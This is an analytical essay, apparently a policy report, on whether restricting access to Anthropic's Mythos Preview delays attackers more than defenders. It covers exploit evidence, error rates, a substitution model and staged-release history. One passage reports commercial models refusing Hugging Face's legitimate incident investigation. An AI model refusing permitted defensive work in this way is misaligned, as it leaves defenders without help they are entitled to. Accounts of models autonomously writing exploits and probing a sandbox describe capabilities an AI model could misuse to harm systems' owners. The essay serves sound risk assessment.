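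Most of the evidence about defended systems comes from Carlini and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, and it is mixed. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, an operating system. Without further human help, it wrote an exploit that would give an attacker anywhere on the internet full control of the server. FreeBSD's defences were on, but those that would normally stop this kind of attack did not cover that piece of code. On Linux, the model combined up to four flaws to let an ordinary user take control of the machine. Yet in several thousand scans it never exploited Linux remotely, because the system's layered defences blocked the attacks. It also exploited flaws in every major browser, and in one case the researchers worked with it to build a web page that could take over a visitor's operating system.

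According to Anthropic's system card, an external partner also found limits to the model's abilities. The partner tested an early version in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, and the model found no new way to escape.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Maintainers had patched less than 1% of the flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from their unpublished reports and exploits. Once Anthropic releases a file, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had that exact file in April. This stops Anthropic from inventing a discovery later, but outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the discovery is any good, and the researchers note that the file could even be empty.

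OpenAI's models provided firmer evidence in July, when they broke into Hugging Face's working servers. The intrusion does not prove Anthropic's claims about its own models, but it is now hard to argue that AI agents can hack only undefended simulations.

Nearly all of these results concern widely used software, which models' training covers best. Security expert Bruce Schneier warns in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (Schneier on Security) that the results may be a poor guide to how Mythos would perform on medical devices or industrial controls. It might do badly on those systems by itself but well for an attacker who supplied the specialist knowledge that Anthropic's testers lacked.

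### How many of the reported flaws were real

In April Anthropic also said Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, objected that the company had not given a false-positive rate, which is how often the model reports a flaw in sound code. Marcus recommended her thread in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* and thought the threat was probably smaller than Anthropic suggested.

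The omission matters because serious flaws are rare. Suppose one function (a short section of a program) in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and a model flags every flawed function but also 5% of the sound ones. In 100,000 functions, it will report all 100 flaws and raise 4,995 false alarms, so only about one report in 51 is real. If it flags only 0.1% of the sound functions, about half of its reports are real. A developer could publish the same list of discoveries in either case. Schneier made the same complaint as Khlaaf, and added that similar models that catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible-sounding flaws in code that programmers have already repaired.

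This objection does not apply to some of Anthropic's evidence. Anyone who has an exploit can run it and see whether it works. Carlini and colleagues also focused on memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically. There is no comparable check for logic errors, such as a login page that lets strangers in.

For the thousands of other findings, Anthropic at first relied on a sample of 198 reports that its contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* stressed that the sample was small for such a large claim.

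By late May, Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, reviewed 1,752 of the high and critical ones. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

This answers much of Khlaaf's objection for the flaws that the model rated severe, but it does not give the error rate of the model's raw output. The firms probably saw a filtered list, because in the procedure that Carlini and colleagues describe, a second run of the model reviews each report to weed out trivial ones. Anthropic also projects from the sample that the scan has found nearly 3,900 severe flaws in total. That assumes the 4,450 unreviewed findings are as accurate as the reviewed ones, which may be optimistic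 because Anthropic said in April that it sent the most severe findings for review first.

Maintainers, the people responsible for the affected software, disagreed with the model more than the outside firms did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security vendor VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) compared the ratings that Claude and maintainers gave the same findings in Anthropic's public ledger. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, but maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely, so maintainers accepted between 47% and 56% of Claude's severe ratings. The outside firms accepted 69% of its severe ratings for flaws they judged real. Maintainers know best how people use their software, but they may play down its faults. The ledger omits the detailed scores behind each rating, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

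Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of findings are real, because the ledger lists 247 as withdrawn or duplicate and only 202 as fixed. It is too early to conclude much from this. The 247 are 9% of all findings in the ledger, which would fit Anthropic's claim, but 55% of those with a final outcome, which would not. Most of the others are still with maintainers, and a withdrawn finding is not necessarily false.

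### The curl case

Curl is a tool for transferring data, with more than 20 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos but never received it, so someone else scanned curl with the model and sent him the results. He gives his account in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). The model examined 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The model also listed about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and nearly all were real.

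Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He attributed the excitement mainly to marketing, but added that curl is only one project and that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. Digital Today reports that some people in the security industry think the result reflects curl's maturity rather than the model's limits.

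Curl's maturity can't fully explain why the Mythos scan found so few vulnerabilities. Curl later released fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old, and the scan had correctly identified at most one of the 18 as a vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes the discoveries to a community effort that followed the scan. However, a community effort can be expected to find more than a single scan, and all 18 flaws were of low or medium severity.

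Mozilla's Firefox 150 release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, according to LWN's *Firefox*, and Mozilla said it knew of no kind of flaw that humans could find and the model could not. Anthropic says this was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Part of the contrast with curl may be that curl had fewer flaws left to find. If a model wrongly flags sound code equally often in two projects, a larger share of its reports will be mistaken in the project that has already removed most of its flaws. Curl's one accepted finding out of five is therefore a poor estimate of the model's accuracy on other projects, and a 90% average is a poor guide to whether a maintainer's next report will be correct.

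### Whether other models could do the same

Even a perfect record would not show that a model adds risk if attackers could get the same help from a model already on sale. AISLE, a security company with its own AI scanning tool, tested this by giving other models, including small and cheap ones, some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models identified the FreeBSD flaw. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, only one fully worked out a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, and a second got partial credit.

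The models did not have to search for these flaws, because AISLE gave them the vulnerable function, often with a hint such as "consider wraparound behavior", as a reader pointed out in the thread *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (evelinag, 2026). For the OpenBSD flaw, that hint is a large part of the answer, because the attack depends on numbers that wrap around when they get too large. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was given the whole program and asked to find a vulnerability. A model that sees only flawed code also cannot raise a false alarm about sound code.

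AISLE's defence is that a good *scaffold*, the software that organises a model's work, would narrow the search and supply such hints anyway. Anthropic's scaffold also narrowed the search, by having the model rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws and then focusing each run on one file. In a follow-up, AISLE used a scaffold to narrow the search, and cheap models such as GPT-5.4-nano rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw. This test was fairer, but it concerned the easier of the two flaws, and the testers knew there was a flaw to find.

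In June, Schneier (2026) went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, saying it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers replied that he could not know this without the data he was criticising Anthropic for withholding. The available comparisons mostly contradict his claim. Anthropic ran CyberGym itself, but AISI's comparison was independent, and Cloudflare, a partner that ran the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories, called it "a real step forward". However, Cloudflare also found it hard to compare the model directly with earlier ones because it worked so differently.

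Schneier has a better case if the claim is only that other models can find many of the same flaws. But Cheng, Lucas and colleagues say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Older models could do some of that work too. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside firm had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, which Mythos Preview did not need. Similarly, an unnamed source in The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) said the new model needed less detailed instructions to find flaws.

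The best-supported claim about marginal risk is therefore that Mythos Preview reduced the expertise an attacker needed in April 2026. That danger is serious, but the claim is narrower than saying the model could do things no other model could. By September, Anthropic was describing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models for cybersecurity, so a danger assessment based on Mythos Preview's lead over other models was already out of date.

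### Biology and the missing control group

Danger is harder to demonstrate in biology. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps people make a dangerous virus, so researchers have to use harmless laboratory tasks instead. Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in February 2026, with 153 novices. Of the 77 who could use AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of the 76 who had only the internet.

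The trial provides no evidence that the models helped people to finish, but it had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, which would nearly double the success rate. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about those of late 2026. A developer that withholds a model because of biological risk is acting mostly on test scores and expert judgement, not on a demonstration of harm. That may be prudent, since the worst outcome could be far worse than a hacked server.

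The biology trial does, however, have one advantage over all the tests of Mythos Preview. It compared people who had a model with people who did not, which is the comparison needed to measure marginal risk. For Mythos Preview, the nearest equivalent is an anecdote. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. They do not report how many engineers tried and failed, or what the same people could have done with Opus 4.6. Anthropic could run a proper trial by giving half of a group of novices Mythos Preview and the other half an existing public model, then having everyone attack a practice network with its defences on. This would take much less time than laboratory work and would endanger nobody.

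### What a developer should publish

Some secrecy about Mythos Preview was necessary because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but publishing totals and error rates would not. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticized the system card for omitting a count of zero-days, a breakdown by severity and a false-positive rate. Some of the missing figures were in Anthropic's other documents, but readers should not have to piece together the evidence themselves. Some figures also differ between documents. Garrity found 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard and 202 in its ledger.

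For outsiders to assess a claim that a model is too dangerous to release, the developer should publish at least:

- the conditions of each test, including what the testers gave the model, which defences they left out, and how much computing power and human help they allowed;
- the number of attempts and failures, and the number of different flaws behind the successes;
- the share of false reports before any filtering, and how often the model reports flaws in code that programmers have already repaired;
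- severity ratings by outsiders, with the detailed scores and an explanation of how the developer chose the sample;
- results on the same tests, with the same scaffold, for its previous model and the best models available to the public;
- an independent test against working defences, or a plain statement that nobody has done one;
- a date by which it will release the details it is holding back.

Anthropic supplied parts of this list, including the missing browser defences, the comparisons with its own earlier models and a deadline for revealing the hashed files. The largest gaps were the unfiltered error rate and a fair comparison with other companies' models. A developer that claims release would cause severe harm should also state which attackers it has in mind and what they would use without the model.

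## Whom a delay in access holds back

Premise 3, that restriction delays attackers more than defenders, can fail because restriction delays only people who cannot get something equally good elsewhere. A state agency may be able to steal the weights, copy the model through distillation or use a foreign rival's model, while a volunteer who maintains free software may have to wait for access.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) works out when this would happen. Commey acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and the inputs are assumptions, so a developer cannot use the preprint to decide whether to release a particular model. The preprint is useful because it separates several claims that people tend to merge when they say a restriction "buys time".

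### Three groups and four policies

Commey separates sophisticated adversaries from opportunistic attackers, as in premise 3, and assumes that only the sophisticated ones look for substitutes. The third group, *distributed defenders*, are the many independent maintainers and organisations that protect their own systems. They work on different code, in different languages and countries, so a few large partners cannot easily replace them.

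The developer already has a finished model and chooses one of four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the model stays on the provider's servers indefinitely, and both sophisticated adversaries and distributed defenders have to look for substitutes.
- **A defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model immediately, and the developer publishes the weights on a set date.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights immediately, with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
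- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes the weights immediately, with few safeguards.

Commey ranks these policies by their effect on society, which may differ from the developer's own interest.

### How long each group waits

Suppose that a group without a substitute has the same chance of finding one each week, however long it has been looking. If it finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ years. The rate covers every route to a substitute. If the routes are independent, their rates add, so a rate of 0.50 for theft and 0.45 for foreign models would give a total of 0.95.

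Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ_S = 0.95 per year and distributed defenders at λ_D = 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Because the actual waits vary by chance, the defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

To compare access at different dates, Commey uses a discount rate ρ, which gives less weight to the future. An event *t* years from now counts for e^(−ρt) of what it would count for today. With ρ = 0.35, a year of access that starts a year from now is worth about 70% of a year that starts today. Access that starts today and never ends is worth 1/ρ, or about 2.86 discounted years.

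Under restriction, a group has a substitute by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Its expected discounted access *A* is that probability multiplied by the discount factor and added up over all future dates:

A = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt)(1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1/ρ − 1/(λ + ρ) = λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).

*A* is 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), or 2.09 discounted years, for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), or 1.90, for defenders. *A* always increases with λ, so under restriction the group that finds substitutes faster gets more access.

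As the middle expression in the formula also shows, each group under restriction loses 1/(λ + ρ) discounted years compared with access from the first day. The loss is 0.77 years for sophisticated adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. Restriction therefore delays sophisticated adversaries less than defenders, and Premise 3 fails for them at the baseline. Opportunistic attackers have a λ close to zero, so they lose almost all of their 2.86 years, far more than defenders do.

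### What release adds by a given date

A government may care more about what each group could do a year from now than about the whole discounted future. Under restriction, a group has a substitute by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Immediate release raises that probability to 1, an increase of e^(−λt). If the model's usefulness to the group is *q*, the expected gain in capability is q·e^(−λt).

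With equal usefulness (*q* = 1 for both groups), release adds 0.39 to sophisticated adversaries after one year and 0.50 to defenders. Defenders gain more because fewer of them would have found a substitute by then. But Commey's own baseline sets *q* higher for adversaries (1.10) than for defenders (0.95).

| Time since release | Adversaries, equal usefulness | Defenders, equal usefulness | Adversaries, *q* = 1.10 | Defenders, *q* = 0.95 |
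|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

With the unequal values, release adds more to adversaries for about the first seven months and more to defenders after that. A small difference in usefulness is enough to reverse which side gains more in the early months, which matter most for a short restriction. In Commey's more extreme example, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model. After a year, release has added 0.68 to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders.

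A model's usefulness to defenders also depends on who they are. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes poorly funded organisations, which have old computer systems and cannot use AI defences against attackers who have AI. For a hospital with nobody to run the model, *q* is close to zero on the day of release, whatever the average for defenders.

### Whether defenders finish in time

A defender-first window is meant to avoid this trade-off, but it protects nobody until the selected defenders have used the model to find flaws and install fixes. Suppose they finish at a rate of μ per year. The window gives them a head start only if they finish before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the developer releases the model publicly at time τ.

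The probability density for defenders to finish at exactly time *t* is μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up over the length of the window gives

P = ∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λ_S t) dt = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The fraction μ/(μ + λ_S) is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The expression in brackets is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

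Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5, which means defenders take just under five months on average. The table also includes a case from the preprint in which defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months.

| Window | Defenders finish first | Adversaries find a substitute first | Public release comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, baseline | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 1 year, baseline | 70% | 27% | 3% |
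| 1 year, slow defenders and fast adversaries | 11% | 88% | 1% |

At the baseline, a three-month window mostly fails because it is too short, and a longer one helps. In the last row, a longer window would help almost not at all, since even one that never closed would succeed only one time in nine. The developer can therefore tell little about a window's value from its length without also knowing how fast both sides are.

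Logan Graham of Anthropic predicted in April that other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. If adversaries took that long on average to find a substitute, and defenders worked at the baseline speed, a one-year window would succeed between 55% and 76% of the time. But Graham was predicting when companies would have such models. Thieves might get one sooner, and criminals whom the companies refuse to serve might get one later.

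Commey's formula also describes one typical deployment. Most of the world's software may belong to people outside the programme, so a success rate of 70% does not mean that 70% of that software would be safe. The formula leaves out repairs that don't work and selected users who leak the model.

### Why fast adversaries do not justify release

Commey argues that even if adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, that does not mean the developer should release the model. Rearranging one of the preprint's results shows why.

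Let *M* be the discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day. Restriction prevents a share ρ/(λ_S + ρ) of it, which is 27% at the baseline. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 4 per year, the share would fall to 8%. As they find substitutes faster, the share approaches zero but never becomes negative, so restriction can become useless against sophisticated adversaries but does not help them do harm. Any case for release therefore has to come from its effects on everyone else.

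Let *N* be the net benefit of release with sophisticated adversaries left out. It includes what defenders and ordinary users gain, minus opportunistic misuse and any losses that the developer cannot reverse. In the version of Commey's analysis that simply adds up harms and benefits, release is better when

N > Mρ/(λ_S + ρ).

If *N* is half of *M*, release is better once λ_S exceeds 0.35, meaning that sophisticated adversaries take less than about three years on average to find a substitute. If *N* is a fifth of *M*, release is better only if they take less than about nine months on average. If *N* is zero or negative, release is worse however fast they are, so their speed can never justify a release that would be a bad idea if they did not exist.

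Opportunistic misuse is one reason *N* might be negative. Even if spies have their own model, giving the same abilities to a bored teenager can still do harm. Safeguards can help even if experts can remove them, because opportunistic attackers may not bother to. Commey assumes that default safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%.

A developer cannot recall published weights, and Commey counts this irreversibility as a one-time cost of open weights. Commey's baseline has no corresponding cost for controlled access, although a provider could also suffer a disaster, such as a break-in that affects all its customers at once.

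If a hostile state already has an equally good model, restricting access does nothing to hold that state back. On the baseline values, in arbitrary units, publishing safeguarded weights brings general benefits, such as privacy and competition, of 0.26 a year. It also adds 0.21 a year in opportunistic misuse and an irreversible loss equivalent to another 0.13 a year. Release is therefore still worse than control in this case, unless it also enables defenders to prevent at least 0.08 a year of harm.

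### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares all four policies using a version of the model in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one. At the baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. Commey warns against reading this as advice, partly because the search allowed no window longer than two years.

Commey then varied thirteen of the inputs at once, in 2,048 combinations spread across chosen ranges, and counted how often each policy came out best. Another 2,048 combinations covered wider ranges.

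| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These are shares of the combinations that Commey chose to test, not probabilities that a policy is right. They also depend heavily on the ranges. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the time in a third set of combinations with narrow ranges, and 32.3% with wide ones. Anyone who wanted a particular result could get much closer to it by choosing the ranges, without changing the equations. Many of the wins are also narrow. Of the defender-first window's 642 wins in the main set, 118 are by less than 0.01.

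In the main set, the share for controlled access falls from 25.3% in the quarter of the range where adversaries find substitutes most slowly to 12.9% in the quarter where they find them fastest. It rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. Across these ranges, the amount of opportunistic misuse therefore affects the choice more than how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. A developer defending a restriction would probably make a stronger case by focusing on opportunistic misuse than on hostile states.

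Commey keeps some influential assumptions fixed throughout. Open release always has about twice the defensive reach of a defender-first window (1.00 against 0.48). This may be reasonable for software that thousands of organisations have each adapted. It seems too generous to open release for a product such as Firefox, where one maintainer's repair protects everyone who installs the update, whether or not they have the AI model. The discount rate is also fixed. A rate of 0.05 would make delay matter much less relative to everything else, because permanent benefits and permanent misuse would count for 20 years instead of 2.86, while the value of delaying sophisticated adversaries would rise only from 0.77 to 1.00 discounted years.

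### Older arguments about publication

Researchers were already arguing about whether openness helps attackers or defenders when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Many borrowed their arguments from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) questioned whether those arguments apply to AI research.

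Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without publication, and whether they could use it. The people who benefit most from publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Commey's λ and *q* quantify much the same two questions. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since a state that needs no help may be one of many potential wrongdoers.

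Shevlane and Dafoe compare hacking with other fields and explain why it may be a special case. Programmers can often fix a software flaw in weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. But criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will often do more harm than good to security. Giving defenders access first is likewise most useful when they can install a fix, and much less useful against a virus with no vaccine.

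Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with Commey about substitutes that competitors release. Commey includes them in λ_S, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not justify publishing something by saying that somebody else soon will. They think researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If five companies each release a model because they expect the other four to, together they cause the fast substitution that each gave as its reason. This objection is strong when the companies could agree to wait, but weaker when a foreign developer will publish whatever they do, because they can then only decide how well prepared their own defenders will be.

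The defender-first window resembles the older practice of setting a deadline for disclosing a software flaw. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) analyses how long a public body should keep a flaw secret while the software's maker prepares a fix. The best deadline lies between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy, because the maker needs both time and a reason to hurry.

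Commey's formula leaves out that second effect, since it gives defenders the same speed however long the window is. Suppose a six-month deadline made them work faster, raising μ from 2.5 to 3.5 and cutting the average time to finish from 4.8 months to 3.4. A six-month window would then succeed about 70% of the time, as often as a one-year window does at the baseline. A developer that restricts a model until further notice sets no such deadline for its partners.

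The comparison with a single flaw is imperfect, because fixing a flaw ends the danger from it, but attackers with a capable model can go on to find others. Secrecy is also less valuable when attackers can search for flaws easily. According to *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, disclosure can be the best policy only when hackers can look for unknown flaws with little effort. AI is reducing that effort, which weakens the case for keeping individual flaws secret for long but does not by itself justify publishing the models that reduce it.

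### A competing estimate for Mythos Preview

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more favourable to the defender-first window. They calculate that the best window for Mythos Preview would have lasted 24 weeks.

Their analysis models a week-by-week race between an attacker and a defender. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and send it out, and then wait about nine weeks until all users have installed it. A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. With their estimates, if both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready after about 7 weeks, before the defender sends out the repair at about 10. An attacker who has only Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, so if only the defender has Mythos Preview, the repair goes out slightly before the attacker is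 ready.

The lead is so small that, on those averages, only about a sixth of users would have installed the repair when the attacker was ready. This fits the modest benefit Landolt and colleagues report, a fall in the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under public release to 0.27 with the window.

But they assume what premise 3 has to establish. Their attackers stay at the level of Opus 4.6 throughout the window and never find a substitute, which in Commey's terms makes λ_S zero until the public release. The researchers got the weekly success rates by asking GPT-5.1 to play five different security experts and estimate the rates from test results. The window is also 12 weeks when the two sides compete over one flaw and 24 when they compete over two, whereas Mythos Preview reported thousands of flaws.

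Faster patching does not always make a system safer. In a numerical example from *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI speeds up both attack and defence. The bottleneck then shifts from patching flaws to finding them, and the expected number of exploits grows without limit. A delay in access that helps defenders write patches may achieve little if they cannot find the flaws before a growing number of attackers do.

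### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a real decision would need and that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long it takes different kinds of defenders, and what it costs them, to get one that they may legally use;
- how long defenders take to turn access into tested and installed protection;
- how many attackers would act only because a public release made it easy, and how much harm they would do;
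- how much extra defensive work wider access would produce, and how the cost of turning a model's abilities into attacks compares with the cost of turning them into protection;
- how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

Existing figures measure the delay attackers face only indirectly. AISI, for example, estimates that leading open models match the hacking abilities of closed ones after four to seven months, but that is the gap between release dates rather than the time any particular attacker needs to gain those abilities.

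Hugging Face's response to the attack in July is one example of how defenders can be held back. According to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, the company's staff first turned to Claude Opus and Fable to investigate, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an exploit and using one. The staff then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Even skilled defenders with access to leading commercial models needed a substitute, and they had one only because another developer had published its model's weights. Commey points out that nobody has estimated how often such refusals occur.

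Developers can change these rates, however. Commey's version of controlled access leaves distributed defenders to find their own substitutes, but a provider could admit them. Admission would be another route to the capability, so its rate would add to their 0.70. An extra 0.25 a year would bring defenders level with sophisticated adversaries. At that rate, a provider would take four years on average to admit a defender who applied, which is not a demanding standard. Faster admission would make premise 3 true at the baseline for sophisticated adversaries as well, without any weights being published, provided that the adversaries could not gain access the same way.

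## Staged release and what the time was used for

Admitting defenders faster helps only if they then repair something. Premise 4 is that defenders use the time a restriction gains them for protection. Developers have now released several models in stages, so there is a record to check this against. The relevant facts in each case are what people did during the restricted period and what ended it.

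### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model on 8 million web pages to continue any text a user supplied. GPT-2 could turn a made-up headline into a full news story with invented quotations and statistics. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and online abuse. Because the model's text was usually new, spam filters might not recognise it. To illustrate the danger, the company built a version that wrote endless good or bad product reviews.

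GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured by number of parameters. OpenAI published the smallest immediately and the others over the next 264 days.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version the public could download | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 0 |
| Early May | 355 million | about 80 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 187 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 264 |

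Researchers disagreed about the decision from the start. Jeremy Howard warned that such technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would drown out all other speech. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared.

OpenAI used the time between releases partly to measure how much risk each larger version of GPT-2 would add. It gave the larger versions to outside partners, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Anyone could already download the 774-million version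 by then, so releasing the full model would raise credibility by only 0.19 points. This was a narrow measurement of marginal risk, and it was possible only because OpenAI had models of several sizes to compare.

Other results were less comforting. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies and got it to produce propaganda for each. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this too low to rely on the detector alone. Synthetic posts may also be rare, in which case most of the posts a detector flags could be human-written. If one post in 100 were synthetic and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

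Meanwhile, others were building their own versions of the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made one that turned out to be weaker than OpenAI's. He planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. In August, two graduate students at Brown University released OpenGPT-2, a replication of the full-size model that cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI withheld its own full version for more than two months after that.

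When OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, it said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. That is weak evidence, because careful propagandists don't announce themselves and convincing fake text is hard to notice. Still, the flood that Howard had warned of did not arrive in those nine months, even though anyone could download a half-size version for the last eleven weeks.

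### What carries over from GPT-2

GPT-2 is weak evidence that later warnings are false alarms, though people often cite it as such. OpenAI's fears were not borne out in the months that followed, which counts a little against developers' judgement of danger. But this is a single case, and OpenAI had presented the danger only as a possibility, whereas Anthropic had working exploits in April 2026.

The case also doesn't show that staged release protects people. OpenAI and its partners spent the time on research, and the only defense this produced was a detector with a serious error rate. Nobody could have corrected the public's tendency to believe a well-written story. If GPT-2 had been as dangerous as OpenAI feared, most people would have been no better protected in November than in February.

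GPT-2's staged release is more informative about replication. The delay worked only as long as nobody else released a similar model, and one $50,000 student project was enough to make it largely pointless. A frontier model of 2026 costs far more to copy, so the threat to a delay now comes more from rival companies than from students. A developer that delays a release should therefore have something for defenders to do in the meantime.

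### Project Glasswing's 63 days

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar models. The eleven launch partners included the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the chip maker Broadcom, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic promised them and the other participants up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and pledged $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

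Credits pay mainly for a model to find flaws and suggest repairs, while donations can pay people to decide whether a repair is safe. The programme therefore offered up to 25 times as much help with the work that AI had made cheap as with human review, which it had not. The reviewers were already short of time. A month before the launch, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described volunteer maintainers whose inboxes were full of vague or mistaken reports written by AI agents. In March, Anthropic and six other organisations had put up $12.5 million to help maintainers cope, according to the Atlantic Council.

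On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. On 9 June, 63 days after the April announcement, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the general public. The original partners therefore had two months with an Anthropic model of this class before the public could use one, and the newcomers had a week at most.

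Two months is short by the software industry's standards. By convention, someone who finds a flaw gives the maintainer 90 days to fix it before making it public. A maintainer who heard about a flaw on the first day of Glasswing therefore had until 6 July, 27 days after Fable 5 came out. With the baseline speeds in Commey's formula, defenders would finish first in a 63-day window only about a third of the time.

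In its May update, Anthropic still gave stronger safeguards on the model as its condition for a general release. It could meet that condition even if no one had fixed any flaws in the software the model can attack, so the release date did not depend on the number of repairs.

### From a suspected flaw to a patch

After a model finds a flaw, several parties have to act before users are protected. For open-source software, one of Anthropic's outside security firms usually checks the flaw and writes a report. The maintainer then has to write and release a *patch* (a change to the code that removes the flaw), and users have to install it.

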